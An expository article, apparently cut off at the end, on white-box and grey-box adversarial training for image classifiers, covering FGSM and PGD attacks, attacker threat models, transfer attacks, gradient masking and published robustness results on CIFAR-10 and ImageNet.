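# White-box and grey-box adversarial training: what each assumes about the attacker and how much robustness it buys

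## Adversarial examples and what an attacker may know

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". An attacker can often make it return the wrong label by changing the pixels in the right pattern, so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the developer generates these examples as the network trains, gives them the correct labels, and trains the network on them.

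Adversarial training comes in two broad kinds, which differ in the source of the altered pictures. In the white-box kind, the developer computes them from the current weights (numerical parameters) of the network being trained. In the grey-box kind, the developer computes them wholly or partly from a separate model or an earlier version of the same network. The protection either kind gives depends on what the attacker knows, and researchers often use conflicting terms for that knowledge.

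Research on adversarial examples in deep networks goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried on every network they studied. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hard to read but still left about half of them correctly labelled.

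### Making an attack

An attack needs a limit, or the attacker could replace the picture. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, and here it usually means the most that any one pixel may change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, every pixel may change at once, each by up to a tenth of the full range. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction moves the output by $\varepsilon m n$. An image has many inputs, so invisible changes to each add up to a large change in the output. The three researchers argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same problem.

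That argument suggests a cheap attack. Training a network means lowering its loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when a network with weights $\theta$ fails to give the correct answer $y$ for the input $x$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, pixel by pixel, which direction makes the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, keeps only the sign of each entry and spends the whole budget in one step:

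$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This takes a single gradient computation. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a one-layer classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting point to hold all the way across the budget, and on a curved loss it may not. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient after each:

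$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection, which moves any pixel that a step carries outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. The attacker can start PGD from a random point within the budget and repeat the run from other random points.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which most later work takes as its starting point:

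$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big)$$

In the inner part, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$, within the budget, that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the developer looks for weights that keep this maximum loss low, averaged over the data. If the inner maximum is close to zero on an input, no allowed change to that input fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee covers only the chosen kind of change.

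Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training uses an actual attack instead. The developer runs FGSM or PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights using the results. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the loss, while Mądry and colleagues trained on the attacked ones. In both cases, the guarantee holds only if the attack comes close to the true maximum. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* therefore classes adversarial training as a heuristic defence, which works well against specific attacks but has no theoretical guarantee of accuracy.

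### Attacks that work on more than one model

Both formulas require gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attacker without the target's weights can still deceive it because adversarial examples transfer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) defines transferability as the ability of an example designed for one model to deceive a different one, often with another architecture. The model that supplies the gradients is the source model, and the one under attack is the target model.

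In their first experiments, Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples made on one network could fool another, even when the two had no training images in common. The success rate depended on the pair of networks and on which one was the source. Examples made on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20.3% of the time, while examples made on the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise fooled neither network, so the transfer depended on the specific perturbation and not only on its size.

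The rates are higher on photographs. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) ran a one-step attack closely related to FGSM, with a budget of 16/256, on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A standard Inception v3 network misclassified 69.6% of the images attacked with its own gradients and 43.8% of those attacked with gradients from Inception v4. Many-step attacks cause more errors in the source model than one-step attacks but, on the evidence Tramèr and colleagues cite, transfer less well, probably because the extra steps fit the change to quirks of the source that the target does not share.

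### What each attacker holds

Attackers who don't have the weights can still differ in what else they know. Tramèr and colleagues formally defined three attackers. They treat a trained network as the output of a training procedure that takes in an architecture, training data and some randomness (the initial weights, the order of the images), and they define each attacker by which of these things the attacker knows.

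| What the attacker holds | White-box | Non-interactive black-box | Interactive black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's weights | yes | no | no |
| Randomness of the training run | yes | no | no |
| Exact training data | yes | no | no |
| Architecture | yes | yes | yes |
| Training procedure, including any defence in it | yes | yes | yes |
| Other samples of the same kind of data | yes | yes | yes |
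| Target's answers to chosen inputs | can compute them | no | yes |

The non-interactive attacker trains a separate model, attacks it, and hopes the resulting adversarial examples transfer to the target. The interactive attacker can also send inputs to the target and read the labels it returns. If the target returns class scores as well, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change, and then run the attacks above without access to the target's weights.

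These "black-box" attackers know the architecture and the training procedure, so a defence cannot depend on being kept secret from them. In their experiments, Tramèr and colleagues also gave the attacker the target's exact training data, which is slightly more than the definition allows, but they always had the attacker train a model with a different architecture from the target's.

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and found that attackers can generally either query the model and see its outputs or have no access at all. They concluded that research often assumes too capable an attacker. Even published query attacks tend to assume more queries than real systems allow. NIST, the US standards agency, acknowledges in its 2025 guidance that the white-box assumption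 is very strong, but defends it as a way to test a system against the worst case. Model weights sometimes leak, and a developer who has tested only against attackers with no knowledge of the model won't know how well it withstands attack after a leak.

### The trouble with "grey-box"

Between full knowledge and none there is a wide space, and researchers have used "grey-box" for most of it.

Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, use "grey-box" for attacks generated with partly trained models. In their main case, the source model is a copy of the target saved earlier in the same training run, so it has the same architecture and training procedure but different weights. They also use the term for attacks from partly trained models with other architectures. Another convention gives the grey-box attacker the training data but not the weights or architecture. In *Wild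 Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field's first decade, the typical grey-box attacker knows what kind of model the target is but has neither its weights nor its training data, and must collect similar data to train a substitute.

Other papers give the grey-box attacker the model's weights. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), the attacker has the architecture and all the parameters, and is unaware only of the defence, which alters each image before the classifier receives it. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that clean images by compressing them, the grey-box attacker knows about the defence and can run it, but cannot take gradients through it. Definitions still vary. In *AESOP* (2026), the grey-box attacker has public facts about the architecture and gradients from a substitute model of the same family. NIST's guidance treats grey-box attacks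 as a range that includes attackers who have the architecture without the weights and attackers who have the weights without the training data.

The claim that a defence withstands grey-box attacks means almost nothing without a list of what the attacker has. *SoK*, a systematic review of attacker knowledge (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), sorts this into information about the model, the data, the training and the defence. Within one category, some items give the attacker others: whoever has the weights can compute the scores, and whoever has the scores can read off the label. There is no such order across categories, since the exact training data does not reveal the weights, or vice versa. Many combinations of knowledge therefore fall between black-box and white-box, with no single midpoint to call grey-box. The review also found that attackers who lack the model can make up much of the loss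 with information about its data or its training.

The word is more useful for training than for attackers. White-box adversarial training means training on attacks computed from the current weights of the network in training. Grey-box adversarial training means training on attacks computed, wholly or partly, from a separate model or an earlier version of the same network. Vivek and colleagues' own method, Gray-box Adversarial Training (GAT), is one instance of the second. Attackers get plainer names:

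- A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the target, including its weights.
- A transfer attack comes from a source model and goes to a different target.
- A query attack relies on sending the target many inputs and reading the answers.
- An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows how the defence works. It can overlap with any of the others.

Under these definitions, "grey-box" describes the attacker's knowledge, not the defender's. The developer always has the weights of the network being trained, so training on attacks made against another model is a choice. It usually requires more resources, because the developer has to train or obtain the other models.

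### What to ask of a defence

People often confuse three things: whose gradients the defender needs during training, which attacker the developers say the defence stops, and which attacker it was tested against. This is partly because they use terms such as "white-box" and "grey-box" for all three.

Tramèr and colleagues' Ensemble Adversarial Training involves different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge in its training, its goal and its main tests. Training uses gradients from the network itself and from several other networks trained beforehand. Tramèr and colleagues aim for robustness against black-box attackers, including those who can query the target, but their main ImageNet tests use only non-interactive attackers, who cannot. Saying only that the network was "trained on black-box attacks" could mislead readers about any of these points.

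A defence can turn out to be far less robust than first reported when an attack is designed specifically for it. With the input transformations in *Countering Adversarial Images*, over 60% of ImageNet images were still classified correctly under the strongest attack tested. Its authors had not managed a successful white-box attack, and they attributed this partly to random choices the defence makes at test time, which the attacker cannot see in advance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reproduced the result, then reported an attack designed for the same defence. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% for the strongest of the transformations, at the smallest perturbation budget considered in the original paper.

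### Why a transferred attack can mislead

A small example shows how testing with a weaker attack can miss a weakness. The target classifier multiplies each of three inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Its weights are (2, −1, 1). In one case where "yes" is correct, the total is 0.3, so an attacker must lower it by 0.3, the margin, to change the answer. The attacker's budget allows a change of at most 0.1 to each input.

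An attacker with the target's own weights runs FGSM. It lowers the first input by 0.1, raises the second by 0.1 because its weight is negative, and lowers the third by 0.1. The total changes by

$$2(-0.1) + (-1)(+0.1) + 1(-0.1) = -0.4$$

and goes from 0.3 to −0.1, so the answer flips. No allowed change does worse, since every input has already moved as far as it may in its most harmful direction. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, for a linear model like this FGSM is exact, and the damage is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.1 × 4.

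Now suppose the attacker has only a source model with weights (2, 1, 1). It agrees with the target except for the sign of the second weight. FGSM on the source lowers all three inputs by 0.1. Applied to the target, that gives

$$2(-0.1) + (-1)(-0.1) + 1(-0.1) = -0.2$$

The total is now 0.1, so the answer is still yes. The one wrong sign halved the attack's effect, because the change to the second input raises the total instead of lowering it. The logistic loss is about 0.55 on the clean input, 0.64 under the transferred attack and 0.74 under the attack computed from the target model. A tester who tried only the transferred attack would wrongly call this input safe.

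Nothing here depends on the model being linear. Write $\delta_s$ for a change computed on any source model. If it stays within the budget, it is one of the changes the inner maximum ranges over, so

$$L(\theta, x + \delta_s, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

The loss from a transferred attack is at most the worst-case loss, so a high loss on transferred attacks means the worst-case loss is also high. A low loss is only weak evidence of robustness, because the worst-case loss could still be much higher.

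This matters more in training than in testing, because training pushes the left-hand side down. Suppose the developer trains the target on attacks from that one fixed source, and the second weight changes from −1 to −3, with the constant adjusting to keep the margin at 0.3. The transferred attack now changes the total by −0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1, which is zero, so the defence looks perfect on the training attacks. But the target's own attack now lowers the total by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, up from 0.4. Real training might not produce this result, especially if it uses several sources or includes the network's own attacks. Still, nothing in the loss on that one source's attacks rules it out, so the developer has to measure whether training on borrowed attacks lowers the true worst case.

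The inequality also applies to attacks made with the target's own gradients. When the loss is curved, FGSM only approximates the perturbation that maximizes it, and an attack made on another model can do more damage. After Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained their MNIST network, it misclassified 17.9% of FGSM examples made with its own gradients and 19.6% of those made on the original, undefended network. The difference is small, but a stronger transferred attack is a warning sign of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients no longer point to its real weaknesses. The error measured with full access to the weights is therefore also a lower bound on the worst-case error. Testers who want a tight bound run PGD for many steps from many random starting points and keep the most damaging result.

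## Training against the network's own multi-step attacks

The standard form of white-box adversarial training is PGD adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017. One of their two test cases was CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as "horse" and "truck". They set the budget at 8/255, which is 8 of the 255 steps between a pixel's darkest and brightest values. For each batch of images, the procedure runs as follows:

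1. Move every pixel by a random amount within the budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move each pixel 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven gradient steps.
5. Update the weights with one ordinary training step on the altered images, using their correct labels.

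Seven steps of 2/255 can move a pixel's value almost all the way across its allowed range, so a poor random start does little harm. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each pass over the data, because each image would get a new starting point in the next pass.

The developer has to repeat the attack because step 5 changes the weights, and a change that fooled the old network may not fool the new one. Mądry and colleagues made PGD attacks on a copy of their CIFAR-10 network that had been trained only on clean images, then tested the PGD-trained network on them. It classified 86.0% of the attacked images correctly, against 87.3% of clean images. A developer who computed every attack once, before training began, would be training on images barely harder to classify than the originals. An attack doesn't stop working immediately, though, and some grey-box methods save time by reusing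 attacks from earlier in the run.

### Danskin's theorem and its gap

Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed, although the most damaging change depends on the weights and moves when they move. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization from 1967. Write the worst-case loss on one image as $\varphi(\theta) = \max_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. If the loss is smooth in the weights and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

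$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The developer can find the worst image, hold it fixed, and train on it like any other image. A small enough training step on that image lowers the worst-case loss.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. Many of their components have sharp corners where the gradient jumps, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an attack that falls well short of the maximum can give a misleading weight update, and that developers commonly stop the attack early. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD doesn't fall far short. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

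However, the end points of those runs lay far apart, so several changes may tie for worst, and the equation above doesn't apply when they do. Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that training on any one of the tied changes would still lower the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved it with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

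It is easy to see how this can happen in a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, both now zero. Suppose two changes to an image give the losses

$$L_1 = 1 + 2a + b, \qquad L_2 = 1 - 2a + b$$

Both losses start at 1. PGD happens to find the first change, whose gradient is (2, 1), and a training step of size 0.1 moves the weights to $a = -0.2$, $b = -0.1$. The first loss falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, so the network is easier to fool than before. A smaller step would also raise the worst-case loss, but by less. Lowering $b$ alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

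Finding that better direction takes more than one attacked image. Latorre and colleagues proposed a method that, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), computes gradients for several adversarial versions of an image and looks for the best combination of them. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with this method than with PGD. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, two very common components. Latorre and colleagues acknowledged that current theory cannot explain why, so the case for PGD training rests mostly on its measured results.

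### What the method assumes

The defender needs labelled images, the network and a lot of computing time, but no second model. The attacker may know everything, including the weights and the defence.

The protection depends on the attack budget and on the norm used to measure it. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any one pixel, while the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that adversarial training gives good measured robustness, but limits that claim to the norm used in training. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from a leaderboard for the 8/255 budget, attacked them under three norms, and reported worst-case failures that a test under one norm misses. A larger budget can also defeat the defence.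 Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the attack budget went just above that value.

Some researchers think the method defends against the wrong attacker. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) argue that white-box attacks are unrealistic against most deployed systems, because their owners guard the weights, and that limits on queries can mostly stop query attacks. They see transfer attacks as the most realistic threat. A network that resists white-box attacks within the budget also resists transferred ones, so their argument is about whether the defence is worthwhile. It has force because white-box robustness takes a lot of computing time and reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

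### The first results

Mądry and colleagues tested their networks with the same budgets they used in training. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly.

| Attack | MNIST, budget 0.3 | CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM on the network itself | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD on the network itself, as many steps as in training | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
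| Strongest PGD tried on the network itself | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
| PGD transferred from a separately trained copy | 95.7% (100 steps, 20 starts) | 64.2% (7 steps) |

An undefended CIFAR-10 network of the same design classified 95.2% of clean images correctly but 3.5% under the 20-step attack. The adversarially trained network's robustness was a large advance in 2017, although Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result far from satisfactory.

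The transferred attacks made the CIFAR-10 network look considerably more robust than it was. With seven steps each, an attack computed on a copy of the network left the network's accuracy 14 points higher than an attack computed on the network itself. The copy had the same architecture and defence, and differed only in its random starting weights.

Robustness also depended on the network's size. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify clean images well. Mądry and colleagues argued that a simple boundary between classes may separate the images themselves, but separating the whole box of allowed changes around each image takes a more complicated one. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% and accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%.

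### What more steps cost

Each attack step needs its own gradient computation, so training takes more computation as the number of steps rises. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured the trade-off between training computation and robustness on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-34-10, a network with 34 layers at ten times the usual width. They trained on one graphics card with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and tested every version with 20-step PGD.

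| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.18% | 22.3% | 435 minutes |
| 3 | 89.95% | 41.38% | 785 minutes |
| 5 | 85.24% | 43.55% | 1,140 minutes |
| 10 | 87.49% | 47.07% | 2,027 minutes |

The returns from adding steps diminish quickly. Going from one step to three raised robust accuracy by 19 points and took less than six more hours, while going from five to ten raised it by 3.5 points and took nearly fifteen more. The poor result with a single step is one reason that single-step training, though fast, needs extra care.

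Ordinary training took Zheng and colleagues 55 minutes, so the ten-step version took about 37 times as long. The attack accounts for only part of that increase. The weight updates alone took 214 minutes, which suggests that the defended network also trained for more passes over the data. Compared with those 214 minutes, the attack made training about nine and a half times as long, close to the ninefold increase in computation per update that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) give in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

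A different loss function can buy more robustness for the same time. TRADES, which Hongyang Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, splits the goal in two:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the network's class scores, and $D$ measures the distance between two sets of scores. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes any shift in the scores under attack, whether or not the clean answer was right, and the developer sets the balance between the two with $\beta$. In Zheng and colleagues' runs with ten attack steps, TRADES reached 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.07% for the standard loss, and took practically the same time. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.13% compared with 87.49%.

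### A common test

All of these robust accuracies depend on the tester's choices, such as the number and size of the attack's steps. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that the robust accuracy of many models that had seemed reliable fell sharply under a stricter test, AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, and it counts an image as robustly classified only if the network gets it right under all four of its attacks.

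*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists two of those attacks as versions of PGD with different loss functions. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square, is a query attack that makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help the attack. It needs no gradients, so gradient masking can't easily defeat it. *Beyond Accuracy* found AutoAttack too harsh to be useful for comparing networks without adversarial training, because nearly all of them fell below 10% accuracy.

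RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. For attacks limited per pixel, the maximum change is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Developers can tune their defences to a fixed test, so the maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks. These results are optional because adaptive attacks take a lot of work and can't be standardized. The maintainers think AutoAttack estimates robustness accurately in most cases if the leaderboard restricts the kinds of model it admits.

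### The current records

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench in July 2026, the newest of which dated from 2024. The top entries for both image collections use MeanSparse (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which is added to a network after adversarial training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
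| The same with MeanSparse | 93.63% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet, 4/255: Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| The same with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% |

When a signal inside the network is close to its average over the training images, the MeanSparse add-on replaces it with that average. Amini and colleagues reason that such small variations carry little information about the label but can be exploited by an attacker. The replacement also makes the gradient zero across that range, and they acknowledge that this masks gradients. They report that robustness also improved under black-box attacks, and that an adaptive attack reduced the gain only slightly. This evidence is decent, but it comes from the defence's designers. The figure for adversarial training alone on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%.

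Bartoldson and colleagues built that network, which took far more resources than the 2017 one. It has more than 316 million weights, the count they give for a slightly shallower version. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they generated synthetic ones with image models and trained on 500 million samples in all, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. They used a familiar training method, with ten PGD steps and the TRADES loss. More data can also make up for a smaller network. With the same computing budget as the previous record holder, which had 267 million weights, a network of 79 million weights trained on more data reached 71.59%, about a point better. On ImageNet, extra data has played little part so far, and by Bunzel's count 29 of the 30 models on the leaderboard used none.

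Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scale can make networks fully robust. They trained networks of many sizes on synthetic datasets of varying size and quality, fitted formulas to the results, and projected that CIFAR-10 robustness levels off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

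They then looked at why the ceiling is not 100%. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, tried to label those pictures. Based on the results, the team judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. In some, the attack had turned one animal into a convincing picture of another. If people could label every image that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked set would be about 90%, in line with the projected ceiling. Three people are a very small sample, but some of the remaining error clearly comes from flaws in the test. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.71% to 79.49%.

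### The loss of clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are less accurate on unmodified images. Bunzel compared each leaderboard model with an undefended network of the same design or, for about half, a similar one. With the per-pixel budgets, the defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. No CIFAR-10 model matched its undefended counterpart, and only one ImageNet model beat its counterpart, by 0.39 points. Fenaux and colleagues found a similar difference on CIFAR-10 with their own selection of models, where accuracy was 94.02% for undefended networks and 87.72% for defended ones.

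Even the most robust models make more errors on unattacked images than the best undefended classifiers do. The most robust CIFAR-10 model is 5.9 percentage points less accurate on these images, and the most robust ImageNet model is 12.2 points less accurate, though part of that gap comes from better designs among the undefended models.

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial training has to lower accuracy on clean data. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some data makes this loss unavoidable. In their example, one strong feature agrees with the correct label 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to reverse it. There are also many weak features, each barely correlated with the label, that together predict it almost perfectly. The attacker can reverse all of these correlations by changing every weak feature slightly. A classifier that uses only the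 strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. A classifier that reaches 99% on clean data has to rely on the weak features, and their theorem caps its accuracy under attack at 19%. More data or better training can't remove this trade-off in the example, because any classifier needs the weak features to exceed 95% on clean data, and the attacker can reverse them.

Tianyu Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that the usual definition of robustness creates much of the conflict, because it requires the same answer everywhere within the budget, even where the correct answer changes. The invalid images that Bartoldson and colleagues found fit this objection. Their preliminary results suggest that attacks during training produce such images too, in which case training penalizes the network for giving the answer a person would give. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training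 Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) follows a related idea. It protects the meaningful parts of each training image from alteration, and reports higher accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

At least some of the early loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. On CIFAR-10, the average clean accuracy of the leaderboard's models rose from 87.0% for those published in 2019 to 91.4% for those from 2024, while the best undefended result stayed close to 99.4%. This does not refute Tsipras and colleagues, whose theorem is about a particular kind of data. It is still unclear how much of what a network learns from real photographs resembles the weak features in their theorem, and how much of the remaining accuracy gap comes from too little data or from labels that the attack has made wrong.

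## How single-step training teaches a network to produce weak attacks

Taking only one attack step speeds up PGD training, but in Zheng and colleagues' tests it gave less than half the robust accuracy of ten steps. Part of the problem is that FGSM, the single-step attack, is weak. Another part is that the developer computes the attack from the network's own gradients, so the weights determine both how the network classifies an attacked image and how strong the attack is. The training loss can therefore fall because the network resists attacks better or because the attacks have become weaker.

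### Two ways to reach a low loss

Tramèr and colleagues showed that these two outcomes correspond to two different minima of the training loss. Write $\delta_F$ for the change that FGSM makes to an image. In the first minimum, the network is robust, and no change within the budget does much harm:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_F, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0$$

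In the second, which they call degenerate, FGSM does little harm but some other change does a lot:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_F, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Single-step training measures only the left-hand side, which is low in both cases, so nothing in the loss favours the robust network.

A made-up model with one input shows what the degenerate case can look like. The budget is 0.1, and an attacker who moves the input by $d$ gets the loss

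$$L(d) = 0.7 + 5d - 1000d^3$$

The slope at the original input is +5, so FGSM moves the input up by the full 0.1. The loss curve bends down before that point, so the loss falls from 0.7 at the original input to 0.2. Moving the input down by 0.1 would have raised the loss to 1.2. Taking smaller steps from the same starting point doesn't help much, because PGD climbs to a small peak near $d = 0.04$, where the loss is about 0.84, and stops.

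A random first step can get around this. If the attacker first moves to −0.05, the slope there is −2.5, and a gradient step of another 0.05 reaches the worst case at −0.1. If the first step happens to go up instead, the gradient step leads back to the original input, so the attacker may need more than one try. Tramèr and colleagues turned this idea into an attack, R+FGSM, which spends part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random move and the rest on a gradient step:

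$$x' = x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(z), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + (\varepsilon - \alpha)\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here $z$ holds a random number for each pixel, equally likely to be positive or negative. The attack still needs only one gradient computation.

### Evidence from ImageNet

The first large networks trained this way were, strangely, more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with FGSM. It correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images attacked by FGSM with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

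Kurakin and colleagues named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and the single step changes the image in a predictable way, so the network can learn to identify the label from the change. They switched to an attack that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which doesn't require the correct label. Tramèr and colleagues call this attack Step-LL. Accuracy on attacked images then dropped back below clean accuracy, to between 72% and 73.4%.

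The fix did not make the network robust to stronger attacks. With a budget of 16, a many-step version of the same attack cut accuracy to 1.5% for a network trained on Step-LL and 0.7% for an undefended one. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also found label leaking in attacks that did not use the true label. It suggests this may happen because, at some small budgets, a step along the clean image's gradient lowers the loss, as in the one-input model above.

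Tramèr and colleagues then examined the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on Step-LL. The table shows the share of images each network misclassified at a budget of 16/256. R+Step-LL takes a random step that uses half the budget, then applies Step-LL.

| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on Step-LL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Step-LL on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
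| Step-LL transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Step-LL in two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| R+Step-LL | 80.0% | 64.8% |

A developer who tested the defended network only on the attack used in training would have thought it almost fully robust. An attacker without the network's weights could do more damage by computing the attack from an undefended network's gradients, and an attacker with the weights could do far more by taking a random step before the gradient step. Against the defended network, a random first step worked better than a first step along the gradient.

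The defended network's gradients had not vanished, and were larger on average than the undefended network's (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they were a poor guide to where the loss was high. On 1,000 test images, Tramèr and colleagues compared the loss from the single-step attack with the loss from an iterative one. The single-step attack reached 19% of the iterative attack's loss on the undefended network and only 7% on the defended one. The defended network's gradients also produced weaker attacks on other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of images attacked with them, compared with 39.2% of images attacked with the undefended network's gradients. So the training had weakened the single-step attack itself, as well as teaching the network to recognize it.

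Training on R+FGSM also failed, though it seemed a natural fix. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues trained a network this way that reached over 90% accuracy against R+FGSM attacks but only 18.0% against 20-step PGD. They proposed Ensemble Adversarial Training, which takes some of its attacks from other networks, while Gray-box Adversarial Training takes them from earlier versions of the network being trained.

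Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling*, tracked when the attack weakens during training. As they trained a small network on MNIST, they divided the loss on attacked images by the loss on the clean originals. A useful attack gives a ratio above 1. With FGSM training, the ratio rose at first, then fell quickly and went below 1 after about 2,000 weight updates. From then on, the network was training on images that the attack had made easier to classify. With PGD training, the ratio rose and levelled off.

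### Signs of gradient masking

Tramèr and colleagues' results are a case of gradient masking, and a reader can often spot it in a paper's published numbers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs:

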